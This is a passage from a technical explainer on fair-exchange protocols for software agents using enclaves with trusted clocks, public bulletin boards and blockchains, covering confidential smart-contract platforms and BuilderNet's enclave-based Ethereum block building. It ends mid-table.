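Pass and colleagues worked out how much a trusted clock helps:

| | Any joint computation | Coin toss |
|---|---|---|
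| Enclaves without trusted clocks | Unfair in general | Unfair |
| One enclave with a trusted clock | Unfair in general | Fair |
| Two enclaves with trusted clocks | Fair, but one party may wait twice as long | Fair, with the same delay |

"In general" matters here, because cryptographers have found some functions that two parties can compute fairly without any special hardware.

### Halving the wait

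In Pass and colleagues' protocol for two enclaves, each enclave computes the result but keeps it from its owner until a set time. The enclaves then move that time earlier in small steps. Time is measured in rounds, each long enough for a message to arrive.

Suppose both enclaves will release the result in round 1,024. They send each other encrypted acknowledgements, and each enclave halves its own release time whenever it receives one:

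| | Row's release time | Column's release time |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| After one acknowledgement each | 512 | 512 |
| After two each | 256 | 256 |
| After three each | 128 | 128 |
| Column's fourth reaches Row | 64 | 128 |

If Row's host now blocks all further messages, Row gets the result in round 64 and Column gets it in round 128. Blocking messages at any other point leaves Column with the same ratio or a better one. If both sides keep sending messages, ten halvings bring the release times down to 1, and both owners have the result by the end of the exchange.

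Older protocols released a secret a few bits at a time, and if one party stopped, the honest party had to compute the rest by brute force. Pass and colleagues pointed out in their conference talk that the halving protocol avoids this wasted computation. Column's enclave already has the answer, so it only has to wait.

If Row's host stops before the first acknowledgement, both owners have to wait until round 1,024. The delay is there because the enclaves exchange their private inputs before they start halving, and Row's host could let Column's input in while blocking Row's own. Row's enclave could then compute the result, but Column's could not. With a start of only 1,024 rounds, Row could wait that long and be the only one to get the result.

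The real protocol therefore starts at 2^λ rounds, where λ is a security setting. With λ = 40 and rounds of a tenth of a second, the initial wait is about 3,500 years, but halving it 40 times takes only a few seconds. If a party stops at the start, nobody gets the result in practice.

For two agents exchanging payments, the result could be a pair of signed transactions, one from each account. Neither transaction leaves the enclaves before its release time. If Row stops at 64, it can submit Column's payment immediately, and Column can submit Row's payment in round 128. The money will still be in Row's account then, as long as Row's enclave has sole control of the account. But if the transactions expire in round 100, only Row gets paid.

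Choudhuri and colleagues object that the party who stops chooses the length of the delay. Suppose a stock market closes in an hour, and Row stops the halving when its own release time reaches 32,768 rounds of a tenth of a second each. Row then gets the result about five minutes before the market closes, while Column gets it 49 minutes after the close.

*Hidden ∆-fairness* (Bayreuther, Berger and colleagues, 2024) reduces this advantage by hiding the release times from the owners. The enclaves randomly choose the starting delay and the rate at which it shrinks. They also randomly choose which enclave has the shorter delay, so a party that stops has only a 50% chance of getting the result first.

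In their example, the market closes in round 6 and each acknowledgement cuts the remaining delay to a quarter. If one party stops in round 2, the remaining delays are 1 and 16, so it can trade before the market closes and the other can't. If it stops in round 1, the delays are 4 and 64 and neither can trade, while if it stops in round 3, both can. A cheat has to stop in exactly the right round without knowing which it is. This makes cheating a gamble but doesn't make the exchange completely fair, and a party with nothing to lose might still try.

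### When only one agent has an enclave

One enclave with a clock is enough for a fair coin toss, given the extra setup of identity keys described earlier. Suppose Row has the enclave and Column has a laptop. They set up an encrypted channel in the first two rounds. In round 3, Row's enclave tosses the coin and sends the result to Column. Row's owner sees it only in round 4. If nothing arrives by the end of round 3, Column tosses its own coin.

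Row's host can block the message, but it has to decide whether to do so before it knows the result, so it can't influence Column's coin that way. Agents could use the coin flip to decide which firm enters a market or which agent commits first. In Chicken, using a fair coin to decide who dares avoids crashes and gives each player an average of 2.5, although two clique programs get 3 each.

One enclave isn't enough for every exchange. Pass and colleagues prove this using two parties who want to swap signatures on a contract. They suppose that a fair protocol exists which takes 20 rounds and guarantees that if one party gets the other's signature by round r, the other gets the first party's signature by round 2r.

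1. Column is due to send the last message. If it stops just before that, it has already received everything it needs, so it has Row's signature by round 20. Fairness requires Row to have Column's signature by round 40 anyway. The last message was unnecessary, so delete it.
2. Row now sends the last message. If Row stops just before that, it still has Column's signature by round 40, so Column must have Row's by round 80. Delete this message too.
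3. Column's program runs on a laptop, where nothing forces it to wait until round 80. It can skip the waiting and finish by round 20, which brings the time limit back to where it started.

The deletions can therefore continue until no messages are left. The two parties would then have each other's signatures without having communicated, which is impossible if signatures are hard to forge.

If both parties have enclaves, Column can't skip the wait, because the clock is inside its enclave. The time limit then doubles with every deletion. After 30 deletions, it exceeds 21 billion rounds, and a guarantee that takes that long to come true doesn't contradict anything.

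An agent without an enclave can therefore take part in a fair lottery, but it can't rely on clocks alone to exchange payments fairly, however good the clock in its counterpart's enclave is.

### What clocks do enclaves have?

Pass and colleagues wrote in 2017 that SGX offered a trusted clock. A separate controller supplied the time on machines that had the clock, and Intel later dropped the service from its SGX software for Linux. Confidential virtual machines have a hardware counter instead. Intel's TDX software controls the counter that the virtual machine reads, and AMD's SEV-SNP has an optional feature, Secure TSC, that protects the counter from the host. These counters measure elapsed time but don't give the date.

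The host can still pause an enclave just after it reads the counter, so a reading proves only that at least that much time has passed. This is enough for the halving protocol, because Row gains by getting the result early. Row's host can't make the counter run fast, and pausing Row's enclave only delays Row.

A rule such as "refuse to pay after noon" is harder to enforce. The host could let the enclave check the time at 11:59, pause it for an hour, and then let it sign. Whoever receives the payment would have to check the time separately.

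All these protocols also assume that an honest agent's messages arrive within a round. On the internet, a broken cable looks the same as a cheating host. Longer rounds reduce false alarms but make every exchange slower.

### Fairness from a public bulletin board

Choudhuri and colleagues found a way to make an exchange completely fair without clocks. They use a public bulletin board where anyone can post messages that nobody can delete. Each post receives a number and an unforgeable proof of publication.

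In their version for enclaves, two agents would proceed as follows:

1. The enclaves check each other's evidence and agree on a secret key.
2. Each agent chooses a secret random token. The agents then compute the result jointly, but receive it only in encrypted form, together with a fingerprint of each token.
3. The agents send each other their tokens and check them against the fingerprints.
4. Either agent posts both tokens on the board and gets a proof of publication.
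5. Each enclave decrypts the result only if its host supplies the tokens and a proof that the post falls within an agreed range of post numbers.

If Row stops during step 2, it may have the encrypted result while Column has nothing. But Row can't decrypt it without Column's token, which is why the tokens have to be secret. If Row stops in step 3, after receiving Column's token but before sending its own, it can still decrypt the result, but only by posting both tokens where Column can read them. Column then gives the same post and proof to its own enclave.

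The range of post numbers stops Row from waiting to post until Column has given up. It also replaces the clock, because the board counts posts instead of seconds. But Column has to keep watching the board until the range has passed.

If two agents use this protocol to pay into a joint purchase, it releases either both signed payments, which gives each agent 3, or neither, which gives each 1. An agent no longer gains by stopping, so the clique program is again an equilibrium, as long as the payments remain valid and the enclaves control the accounts.

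Choudhuri and colleagues suggest that Google's certificate transparency logs, which record websites' certificates, could serve as the board. Blockchains whose participants sign each block also work. Bitcoin's proof of work is weaker because an attacker with enough time could produce a false proof, although an enclave with a clock can limit that time. If the board fails, the agents lose fairness, but their inputs stay private and the result stays correct.

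Honest agents can usually avoid the board. After exchanging tokens, they can swap shares of a key to a second encrypted copy of the result. If one stops during this swap, the other still has both tokens and can use the board.

The guarantee has one known gap. Bayreuther and colleagues report that Paul and colleagues found an attack that works if the joint computation in step 2 doesn't ensure correct results. If Column's encrypted copy contains the wrong result, Column won't learn the correct one even by decrypting at the same time as Row. Paul and colleagues proposed a protocol that resists this attack.

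A board can also make one enclave sufficient, as *How to Design Fair Protocols in the Multi-Blockchain Setting* (Gaddam, Kumaresan and colleagues, 2023) describes. Suppose only Row has an enclave, and both agents have sent it their inputs. The enclave encrypts the result for Column and gives Row nothing until Row supplies proof that the encrypted copy is on the board. Column can then decrypt the copy without an enclave of its own. The impossibility proof for one enclave still holds, because it assumes that the parties have no such board.

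### Exchanges that wait for an event

Some deals must wait for an event. *Synchronizable Exchange* (Kumaresan, Raghuraman and Sealfon, 2020) proposes a building block for these deals. Two parties first load it with their private inputs. Either party can later trigger it by supplying data that passes an agreed check, and both then receive the output.

For example, Row could load a signed payment and Column could load the password to a dataset, with the rule that a signed approval from an auditor triggers the exchange. Whoever gets the approval first can trigger it, and both sides receive what they are owed.

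Kumaresan and colleagues didn't say how to build this in practice. Gaddam and colleagues supplied the first implementation, using enclaves and a blockchain. If both parties have enclaves, the steps are:

1. Both enclaves receive the inputs, and each posts a token to confirm this. Neither continues without proof that both tokens are on the blockchain.
2. Row gives its enclave the triggering data. The enclave checks the data, computes the output and encrypts it with a key that only the two enclaves share.
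3. Row posts the encrypted output and returns the proof of publication to its enclave, which then releases the output to Row.
4. Column takes the post and the proof from the blockchain and gives them to its own enclave, which checks the triggering data and releases the output to Column.

If only Row has an enclave, only Row can trigger the exchange. The exchange is still fair in the cryptographers' sense, since Row can't get the output without Column getting it too. But Row can wait, and never trigger the exchange if the deal turns out badly. If the price of the dataset might fall before the deal closes, this gives Row a free option, and Column should charge for it or insist on a time limit.

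Kumaresan and colleagues also prove that any number of parties can compute any function fairly if every pair has its own synchronizable exchange. This helps companies that don't all share one blockchain. Suppose each pair among companies A, B and C has its own private blockchain. If A posts a token only on the one it shares with B, C can't see it, so the simple method of waiting for everyone's token fails.

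Gaddam and colleagues instead split the result into shares and release them in a fixed order. Triggering each release requires all the earlier shares, and both parties to that exchange receive those shares along with the new one. A cheating party therefore can't get an honest party's share without giving that party what it needs to continue. If up to t parties may cheat, the protocol needs t parties with enclaves, each of which must share a blockchain with every other party.

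Simpler tools may be enough when one agent sells its work to another. In *Fair Marketplace for Secure Outsourced Computations*, Dang, Le Tien and Chang (2018) have a client put money in escrow and a seller run the client's program in an enclave. The enclave encrypts the output so that the client can't decrypt it without letting the seller collect the payment. It also measures the work as the program runs and issues payment promises, each for the total owed so far. The seller can cash the latest promise at any time, so a job that stops halfway still earns half the fee. In tests, this added as little as 3% overhead to a computation-heavy job.

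## What do blockchains add to enclaves?

An enclave depends on its host for electricity, storage and network access. A dishonest host can switch the enclave off, restore an old state, or run several copies and keep the most favorable outcome. A blockchain is a record that many computers maintain together, so no single host can rewrite it. A blockchain can stop a host from profiting by restoring old states or running extra copies. Because it also records who owns digital assets, it can carry out a deal without further help from the owners.

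### How a restart undoes a commitment

Suppose Row hosts a shared enclave that runs both agents' programs. Column submits Oesterheld's simulation program with ε = 0.05, and Row submits "always defect". Row should then average a payoff of 1.2, because Column's program cooperates with a defector only one time in twenty.

Whenever Column's program defects, Row's host restores the enclave to its state before the run and tries again with new random numbers. Column's program cooperates after twenty runs on average, and the host forwards only that result. Row gets 5 and Column gets 0, even though the program ran exactly as written and the evidence of this is genuine. *Ekiden* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) calls this a grinding attack.

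Programs that use no random numbers are vulnerable too, because the host can change the input. If Column's program considers only one offer per buyer, Row can restart the enclave after each refusal and offer a dollar more, until the offer reaches Column's secret minimum.

### Adding the attacks to the model

Pass and colleagues' formal model, G_att, rules these attacks out by assuming that an enclave always continues from its latest state. *AGATE* (Martinico and Kohlweiss, CSF 2025) replaces it with a model that has three settings: the features an enclave's program can use, such as a clock; the attacks open to a dishonest host; and the contents of the attestation. A protocol's designer then has to state the fewest features the protocol needs to be secure and the most attacks it can withstand.

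An abort attack erases the enclave's working memory but not its saved data. To represent forks and rollbacks, the model keeps a copy of the enclave's state after every call. A fork lets the host run an old copy alongside the current one, and a rollback replaces the current one with an old copy. A rollback is therefore a fork in which the host abandons one branch. The difference matters if an attacker controls a machine only temporarily, because the honest owner may get back an enclave that has lost its recent history.

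Martinico and Kohlweiss also show how to remove rollback. They wrap the program in code that keeps a digest, a short hash of the enclave's state, in storage that the host can't rewind:

```
on each call:
    if digest(current_state) != stored_digest:
        abort
    output = run the program
    stored_digest = digest(new_state)
    return output
```

An attempted rollback now only aborts the enclave. The order of the last two lines matters because a host that interrupts the enclave before it updates the digest hasn't seen the output, so it can't use the output to decide whether to roll back. Storage that the host can't rewind is hard to find, and Martinico and Kohlweiss assume it is available.

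### Tying each step to a ledger entry

A blockchain could provide that storage, but saving the enclave's state there isn't enough. As Kaptchuk, Green and Miers explain in *Giving State to the Stateless*, an enclave without a reliable clock has only the copy of the ledger that its host supplies. The host can supply last week's copy, with its genuine proofs of publication, and the enclave will accept the old state as current.

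Their solution is to put the inputs on the ledger. The host keeps the encrypted state, which includes a counter. Before each step, it posts a commitment to the program's next input, labelled with the enclave's identifier. The enclave runs the step only if:

1. the proof of publication is valid,
2. the ledger has as many entries for this enclave as the counter predicts, and
3. the latest entry matches the input that the host has supplied.

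The host can still replay an old copy of the ledger, but it then has to supply the old input too, so it learns nothing new. The enclave also has to compute its random numbers from the input and a secret key, since otherwise each replay would produce new ones.

In the first example, Column's program would now get the same random number every time Row's host restarted it. The number depends on a key inside the enclave, so Row couldn't predict it before posting an input. The agents should also agree on the enclave's identifier beforehand. Otherwise, Row's host could abandon one series of entries and start another.

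If each ledger entry points to the one before it, the host needs to give the enclave only that enclave's entries, not the whole ledger. The program can also refuse to continue until the host has posted a particular message or made a payment. Kaptchuk and colleagues warn that criminals could use this for ransomware that releases a victim's files once a payment appears on the ledger, with nobody online to run it. Such a program would make the kind of binding threat that program equilibrium allows.

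All this assumes that a host can't forge the ledger. On proof-of-work blockchains such as Bitcoin, anyone with enough computing power can produce valid blocks, so Cheng and colleagues have the enclave set a time limit. The enclave issues a new random number and accepts a proof only if the host shows, before the limit, that the number is on the blockchain with enough blocks after it. With 80 blocks and a limit 1.6 times the expected time, an attacker with a quarter of the network's computing power would need about 2¹¹² attempts to forge a proof. An honest host would fail about once in 500,000 tries, but it would wait 13 hours for each proof on Bitcoin, which adds a block roughly every ten minutes.

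### How a confidential smart contract works

A smart contract is a program that a blockchain's participants run together, and it can own assets. Every participant repeats an ordinary smart contract's computation, so its code, inputs and state are public. A confidential smart contract runs inside enclaves, and the blockchain stores only its encrypted state.

Ekiden, a prototype of this design, has three kinds of participants: clients, compute nodes and consensus nodes. Clients use the contracts and need no special hardware. Compute nodes run the contracts in enclaves. Some of the compute nodes also form a key management committee. Consensus nodes maintain the blockchain and don't need enclaves. A request goes through these steps:

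1. The client encrypts its input with the contract's public key and sends it to a compute node.
2. The compute node downloads the contract's code and encrypted state and loads them into an enclave with the input.
3. The enclave proves to the committee which contract it is running, receives the keys, and runs the contract.
4. The enclave encrypts the output with a fresh key and sends it to the client, who confirms receipt.
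5. The enclave sends the new encrypted state to the consensus nodes, with evidence and a hash of the state it started from. They reject the update if the contract has since moved on from that state.
6. Once the enclave has proof that the update is on the blockchain, it sends the client the key to the output.

A host can still run the contract on an old state, but the consensus nodes reject the update and the output stays locked. If a host switches its enclave off, another compute node can take over, because the blockchain has the state and the committee has the keys.

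The committee divides each contract's long-term key k into shares. For each period t, the contract uses a temporary key H(t)ᵏ, where H is a hash function. Each committee member computes its part of this key from its own share, and the compute enclave combines the parts without anyone reassembling k. Members also limit how many keys they give to each compute node per period. Someone who breaks into a compute enclave therefore gets a limited number of temporary keys, which don't open older data.

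Cheng and colleagues assume that attackers can read the contents of some enclaves but can't forge evidence. The physical attacks of 2025 broke the second assumption. This matters for any contract that holds money. The consensus nodes check a signature and don't repeat the computation, so an attacker with a stolen signing key could sign a false result.

### The platforms now running

Oasis Sapphire, Secret Network and Phala have all run contracts of this kind, but they distribute the keys differently:

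| | Who executes | Who holds the keys | What a breached compute enclave exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ekiden | One or a few compute nodes | A committee, in shares | A limited number of temporary keys |
| Oasis Sapphire | Validators with at least 5 million staked ROSE tokens | A committee whose members need governance approval | Current keys, but not past transactions |
| Secret Network | Nodes with SGX | Every SGX node, each with the whole network seed | The seed, which opens all private transactions |
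| Phala, with SGX | Groups of enclaves called clusters | The enclaves | Cluster keys and contract data |

Oasis is closest to Ekiden. Its 2020 design paper, *The Oasis Blockchain Platform*, describes separating execution from consensus so that a smaller committee can execute each contract. Oasis said that the attacks of autumn 2025 didn't affect its network. The network's most sensitive parts use an older version of SGX with a different form of memory encryption, and a forged attestation isn't enough to join because the blockchain also checks an operator's stake or approval. Keys for encrypting transactions change every period, and the enclaves erase the old ones to protect past transactions. However, an enclave that runs a contract still has to read the contract's current state.

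Oasis had earlier said, in response to a flaw called Æpic, that enclave vulnerabilities put no funds on its network at risk. That may be true of its tokens, but an agent could still lose money if a breach revealed the highest price its program would pay.

Secret Network is much more exposed to a single breach because its nodes share a seed, which SGX.Fail's *How Stuff Gets eXposed* describes as a master decryption key for private transactions. Processor flaws published in August 2022 could already have revealed the seed. In 2025, the WireTap researchers joined Secret's test network with forged evidence and received the seed, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*.

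Secret Network responded by admitting only approved nodes and changing the seed, although it had no evidence that anyone besides the researchers had extracted the seed. By January 2026, it had relaxed the restriction on nodes. According to its roadmap, new validators can join by a governance vote, and any node on Microsoft's Azure cloud can join freely (Secret Network, 2026). Secret Network is also considering splitting the seed among nodes, but acknowledges that this would not fully protect it from physical attacks. Its enclaves keep the old seeds to read old data, so changing the seed doesn't protect that data from someone who already has an earlier seed.

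The network's future then became uncertain for other reasons. Secret Labs was stepping away from the blockchain, according to *Community Continuance of Secret Network (L1)* (Loud, 2026), a draft posted in July after an incident involving a bridge to other blockchains. In the draft, Loud offered to lead the network's continuation. *Upcoming Secret Network 1.26 Upgrade* (2026) scheduled a vote on the handover for August and gave 1 September as the date the core developers would withdraw their support. An agent that locks up funds for a year also depends on somebody maintaining the platform for that long.

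Phala announced that it would replace SGX with Intel TDX and Nvidia's confidential computing, according to the security company Hacken. The switch doesn't remove the physical threat. In its *TEE.fail* announcement (2025), Intel confirmed that researchers had extended the memory attack to newer Xeon processors, including those that support TDX, and that it still considers such attacks out of scope.

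*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* points out that adding operators makes a network's results more reliable but its secrets less safe. If many operators run the same contract, one honest operator can expose a wrong result. But if 100 operators hold the same secret and each has an independent 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Splitting the secret among them solves this but makes the computation slower. The essay's author, who works on such a network, would not yet trust one with a billion dollars.

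### Two agents and a contract

Suppose Row and Column each own a digital licence, recorded as a token on a blockchain. Each licence is worth $100 to its owner and $300 to the other agent. If they swap, each has $300, and if they don't, each has $100. If only Column hands over its licence, Row has $400 and Column has nothing. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, and a confidential smart contract could run it as a program game:

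| Step | What happens | What it supplies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Row and Column check the contract's code and evidence, and each transfers its token to the contract. | Enforcement: neither owner can now withhold the token. |
| 2 | Each agent encrypts a program with the contract's public key and posts it. | Secrecy: neither owner can read the other's program and choose a reply. |
| 3 | Any compute node loads both programs into an enclave, which gives each one the other's text and runs both. | Liveness: if one node stops, another can do the work. |
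| 4 | The consensus nodes check the evidence and record the result, which moves the tokens. | Finality and enforcement: the result can't change, and neither owner has to carry it out. |
| 5 | If there is no result by an agreed block, each owner can reclaim its token. | Liveness: nobody's token stays locked for good. |

If both agents submit the clique program, they swap and each has $300. If Row submits anything else, Column's program keeps its licence and Row has at most $100. If Row prevents a result, both agents get refunds and Row has only $100. In the earlier example without a contract, Row could gain by cutting the power after Column had paid, but here no tokens move until the result for both agents is final.

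The contract also improves on the exchange of sealed programs, in which an agent could refuse to unseal its program. Once both programs are on the blockchain, the contract can unseal them without either owner's cooperation.

The refund rule should be in an ordinary public contract that doesn't need an enclave. Otherwise, a flaw that forced every operator to switch off its enclaves could trap the tokens. The deadline should also leave plenty of time for step 3. A refund and a result can't both take effect, so an agent that regretted its program might try to delay the result until the refund was available.

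If the programs are short and contain no secrets, the agents may not need enclaves. An ordinary smart contract can accept both programs, show each one the other's text, run them and move the tokens, much like the single computer in Tennenholtz's setup. Each agent would first post a seal and would lose a deposit if it didn't open the seal. Enclaves add secrecy and cheaper computation. Cheng and colleagues calculated that adding two numbers a million times in an Ethereum contract cost $26.55 in August 2017, about 100 million times the price on an ordinary cloud computer. In their tests, Ekiden handled up to 600 times as many transactions per second as Ethereum did then.

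### Blockchains as commitment devices for AI agents

*Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (Sun, Stephenson and colleagues, 2023) argues that AI researchers should study such systems. Much of the research on cooperation between AI agents assumes that the agents can make binding commitments or have an honest mediator. But a mediator may have interests of its own, and the paper cites the US government's antitrust case over Google's advertising auctions as an example. Laws and regulations may also be too slow for games between software agents. On blockchains, programs already make binding commitments to strangers with millions or billions of dollars at stake, so researchers can see which ones survive attack. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that build or invest in this technology.

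An appendix to the paper describes a problem for program equilibrium that a shared ledger could help solve. Two self-driving cars at a junction might inspect each other's programs and agree to obey a common signal. But a car that reads "proceed with caution" as "go fast" does better, and its owner might be able to cause this mistake without changing the program. So the cars need proof that they received the same input, as well as proof of each other's code. A ledger can prove that they received the same input if the input is posted on it, but it can't show that a camera saw a traffic light correctly.

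Sun and colleagues also warn that whoever decides the order of transactions can see the agents' commitments, simulate the outcome and insert a transaction of their own just before or after. Encrypted programs make this harder because there is less to simulate.

A player could also bribe the mediator. In the paper's traffic game, a driver averages about 4.3 if the signal is random and gets 7 if it always favours that driver, so the driver would gain from any bribe below about 2.7 per game. A single favourable signal wouldn't prove bribery, since it could occur by chance. If a contract computes its random numbers inside an enclave, from inputs already on the ledger, the mediator can't choose the signal.

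Even if the contract worked perfectly, agents could still lie about their private information. An agent could also flood the network to delay its rival's commitment, which would help it in a game like Chicken, where the first to commit has an advantage. Sun and colleagues cite experiments in which an agent learned to propose contracts that gave it nearly all the gains from cooperation, and a blockchain would enforce such contracts as reliably as fair ones.

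### What a blockchain can't enforce or hide

A contract can enforce only promises about assets on its blockchain. For other promises, the usual remedy is a deposit that the agent loses if an outside observer reports a breach. With the payoffs used earlier, defecting against a cooperator gains 2. If the observer catches a defector with probability q, the deposit D deters defection only if

D ≥ 2/q.

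At q = 1/2, each agent must deposit at least 4, although mutual cooperation is worth only 3. The observer also becomes a new mediator whom someone might bribe.

Blockchains are also slow. If every message in a negotiation needs its own ledger entry and the blockchain adds a block every 12 seconds, as Ethereum does, 20 offers and their replies take eight minutes. Two enclaves communicating directly can exchange them in about two seconds. Agents can avoid most of this delay by negotiating privately and using the blockchain only for deposits, final programs and payment, but the ledger then doesn't protect the negotiation against restarts.

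Encryption also leaves a good deal visible. In the licence example, anyone could see which accounts made deposits, when they posted programs, roughly how long the programs were, and whether the tokens moved. If there was no swap, Row would learn that Column's program had rejected Row's. A rival could learn from the deposits alone that the two companies were talking. The encrypted programs stay on the blockchain permanently, so a key that leaks years later could still expose an owner's strategy.

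### Using enclaves as a second layer

Because enclaves can be attacked, some designers make sure that the money doesn't depend on them. *Crossroads* (Austgen, Vilardell and Juels, 2026) describes a system that holds assets from many blockchains and tracks their ownership on a single one. It restricts the use of keys in the same way as the Liquefaction wallet, but the keys are split into shares held by a committee instead of being kept whole in an enclave. The committee signs a withdrawal only if a public smart contract authorises it.

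Austgen and colleagues prove that users can always withdraw their full balance as long as enough committee members are honest. Their design can optionally include enclaves, signatures that identify dishonest members, and a council that can freeze withdrawals. A prototype connects Bitcoin, Ethereum and Solana, and Oasis has adopted many of the components for a wallet toolkit called Privana.

For two agents with secret programs, such a committee could hold the deposits while enclaves evaluated the programs. An attacker who broke one enclave might then learn the programs, but wouldn't get the committee's keys. The attacker could still make that enclave produce a false result, so each committee member should run the programs in its own enclave and sign only the result it obtained. To steal the deposits, an attacker would then have to corrupt enough members or their enclaves to reach the signing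 threshold. However, every member's enclave would contain both agents' secrets, and any one enclave could leak them.

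## What has happened where rival Ethereum traders rely on shared enclaves?

Rival traders on Ethereum have relied on shared enclaves with a lot of money at stake. In November 2024, three companies began running the same attested program to assemble Ethereum's blocks, and competing traders sent it orders they would want to hide from one another. The program then built a large share of Ethereum's blocks, but by December 2026 its block-building part no longer ran in enclaves.

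### How Ethereum fills a block

Every 12 seconds, Ethereum picks one validator, a participant who has deposited its currency, ETH, to propose the next block of transactions. Traders can profit from the order of those transactions. If someone buys a large amount of a token on an exchange that runs on Ethereum, the price there rises, and a trader whose transaction comes immediately afterwards can sell the token at the higher price and buy it back more cheaply elsewhere. Traders call this a backrun. In a sandwich attack, the trader also buys just before the large purchase, so the victim pays more. The profit available from choosing and ordering transactions is called maximal extractable value, or MEV.

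Most validators sell this choice instead of making it themselves, an arrangement called proposer-builder separation. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Order Flow Exclusivity and Value Extraction Mechanisms*, describe the steps:

1. Traders called searchers look for profitable opportunities. They send builders bundles, which are short sequences of transactions in a fixed order, and offer a payment for including them.
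2. Builders combine bundles and ordinary transactions into complete blocks.
3. Each builder offers the validator a payment for choosing its block. The offers go through relays, which check the blocks and pass on the highest bid without the block's contents.
4. The validator signs the highest bid, and the relay releases the block.

The software that runs this auction, MEV-Boost, accounted for more than 92.5% of blocks as of December 2025.

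### Why traders withhold their orders

A builder has to read a bundle to use it, so it could copy the trade, put its own version first and keep the profit. *Builders' Defection and Incentive Compatibility*, an analysis on an Ethereum research forum, points out that a searcher whose trade fails can't tell whether the builder copied it or a competitor won. Searchers therefore have to rely on a builder's reputation, run their own builder, or send their best bundles to a single builder they trust.

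Exclusive deals of this kind waste value. If one builder has exclusive access to a bundle that pays 3 ETH and another has exclusive access to a compatible bundle that pays 2 ETH, only one of their blocks can win, although a block with both bundles would have paid 5 ETH. *Boost+* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem and gives the example of Banana Gun, a trading service that sends its bundles of trades in niche tokens only to the builder Titan.

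The deals also concentrate the market. In late 2022, no builder had more than 20% of it, but by September 2024, Titan and another builder, Beaverbuild, together had 87.7%. Zhang, Liu and colleagues found 75 exclusive streams of orders in two years of Ethereum transactions, up to August 2025. These streams supplied about 71% of builders' trading revenue. A new builder needs such orders to win blocks, but searchers prefer to send them to builders that already win often.

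### From a test network to three operators

Flashbots, the company behind the *Zero Trust Execution Environments* essay, spent several years trying to make builders trustworthy. It began by running Ethereum's standard software inside SGX, then ran a block builder there on a test network, as it reported in *Block building inside SGX*. In 2022, it proposed SUAVE, a shared network on which many parties would build blocks together. Flashbots' *Decentralized building wat do* sets out the stages of such a plan, from private servers on company cloud accounts to a global network that any single machine can join or leave without permission.

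Flashbots then built something more modest. Intel TDX, which protects a whole virtual machine, made it easier to run complex software at a useful speed. Flashbots had built its first blocks inside TDX by May 2024, and that September it published *Searching in TDX*, about moving the searchers' own programs into enclaves as well.

BuilderNet, which followed, is a block builder that several companies can run at once. It produced its first block in a test on 12 November 2024 and opened to the public two weeks later. According to BuilderNet's launch announcement, the first operators were Flashbots, Beaverbuild and Nethermind, an Ethereum engineering company. From the start, Flashbots sent the network every order it received. Beaverbuild, the largest builder since 2022, kept its own builder at first but later retired it and began moving its customers to BuilderNet.

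Flashbots and Beaverbuild had been competing for the same blocks. Each then began sending its customers' orders to machines the other operated, relying on an enclave to stop the other from reading them.

### Checking the builder before sending a trade

BuilderNet's *Verifiable system integrity* describes how the enclave version worked:

1. The developers published the source code and a reproducible build process for a virtual machine image.
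2. BuilderNet published a list of the measurements it accepted.
3. An operator started the image in a TDX virtual machine.
4. A trader's software downloaded the list, connected to the operator's machine and compared its evidence with the list.
5. If they matched, the trader's software accepted the machine's certificate and used it to open an encrypted connection for sending bundles.

Steps 4 and 5 take only a few commands, which BuilderNet's servers display to anyone who visits. But the commands use BuilderNet's list, so a trader who doesn't also rebuild the image is trusting whoever maintains the list. The documentation's example is for Microsoft's Azure cloud, where the trader must also trust Microsoft's part of the evidence.

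Each new version of BuilderNet needs new measurements. Version 1.6 came out in December 2025 with a new set and an updated build toolchain (BuilderNet, 2025). Traders who kept their own lists of measurements had to review the changes or stop sending orders, the same choice that owners of clique programs face after a patch.

From version 1.3, in April 2025, BuilderNet could reconfigure the algorithms that merge bundles without releasing a new version, so these changes did not produce a new measurement. This is an example of the remote-settings problem, although the attested code limits what the settings can do.

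### Who sees an order, and when

An order-flow auction lets searchers bid for the right to backrun an ordinary user's transaction, and gives the user part of the proceeds. Flashbots' version, MEV-Share, reveals only selected details to searchers, because a searcher who saw the whole transaction could use it in a sandwich attack. The user receives 90% of the eligible value by default but is not guaranteed a payout, according to EconoTimes' *Ethereum's Block Ordering Can Reward Searchers and Cut Swap Output*.

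Hiding details protects users but makes it harder for searchers to find the best trade. A searcher's program inside an enclave can use more information if the enclave stops it from reporting what it learns to its owner before the block is final. The searcher's strategy also stays private. This is much like the inspector that forgets, but here the secret loses most of its value within seconds.

Even when BuilderNet's nodes ran in enclaves, other parties saw some of the data before a block was final:

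| Party | What it could see |
|---|---|
| Searchers in the auction | Selected details of users' transactions |
| The host of a BuilderNet node | Encrypted traffic and its timing |
| Other BuilderNet nodes | Every order, inside their own enclaves |
| Builders outside BuilderNet | Bundles whose senders allowed forwarding |
| The relay | The complete block |
| The validator | The bid and a short header, until it signed |

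The obvious gap is the relay, which doesn't run in an enclave and receives complete blocks before anyone has committed to them. In the discussion *Updated MEV-Boost relay settings*, a participant worried that BuilderNet's criteria for choosing relays could entrench a few relays, or even one. The participant counted only three fast relays, including Titan's.

In *Questions about BuilderNet Block‑Building, Refund Rule, and TEE Guarantees*, the team says BuilderNet also stores orders in an archive to calculate refunds. According to the launch announcement, receiving transactions and storing data both depended on centralised infrastructure.

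### How the refund rule works

Builders pay for exclusivity, so privacy alone wouldn't persuade a searcher to give up an exclusive deal. When BuilderNet launched, builders were withholding nearly 1,000 ETH a week from validators and passing almost all of it to the suppliers of exclusive orders. BuilderNet offered similar payments to everyone who sent it orders, using a public formula.

The formula begins with the total payment v from the most valuable block that BuilderNet can build. It then calculates v₋ᵢ, the value of the best block without sender i's bundles. The sender's contribution is

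μᵢ = min(bᵢ, v − v₋ᵢ),

where bᵢ is what the sender offered to pay. If BuilderNet pays the validator c for the block, the sender's refund is

(μᵢ / Σμⱼ) × min(v − c, Σμⱼ).

BuilderNet pays the validator, then divides what remains among the senders in proportion to their contributions. No sender gets back more than they contributed.

*Refund rule*, a guide for searchers, gives an example in which Row bids 6 ETH for an arbitrage opportunity and a rival bids 5 for it. Column bids 4 ETH to close out someone's unpaid loan, and its rival bids 1. The best block contains Row's and Column's bundles and is worth 10 ETH. The best block would be worth 9 ETH without Row's bundle and 7 ETH without Column's.

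| | Row | Column |
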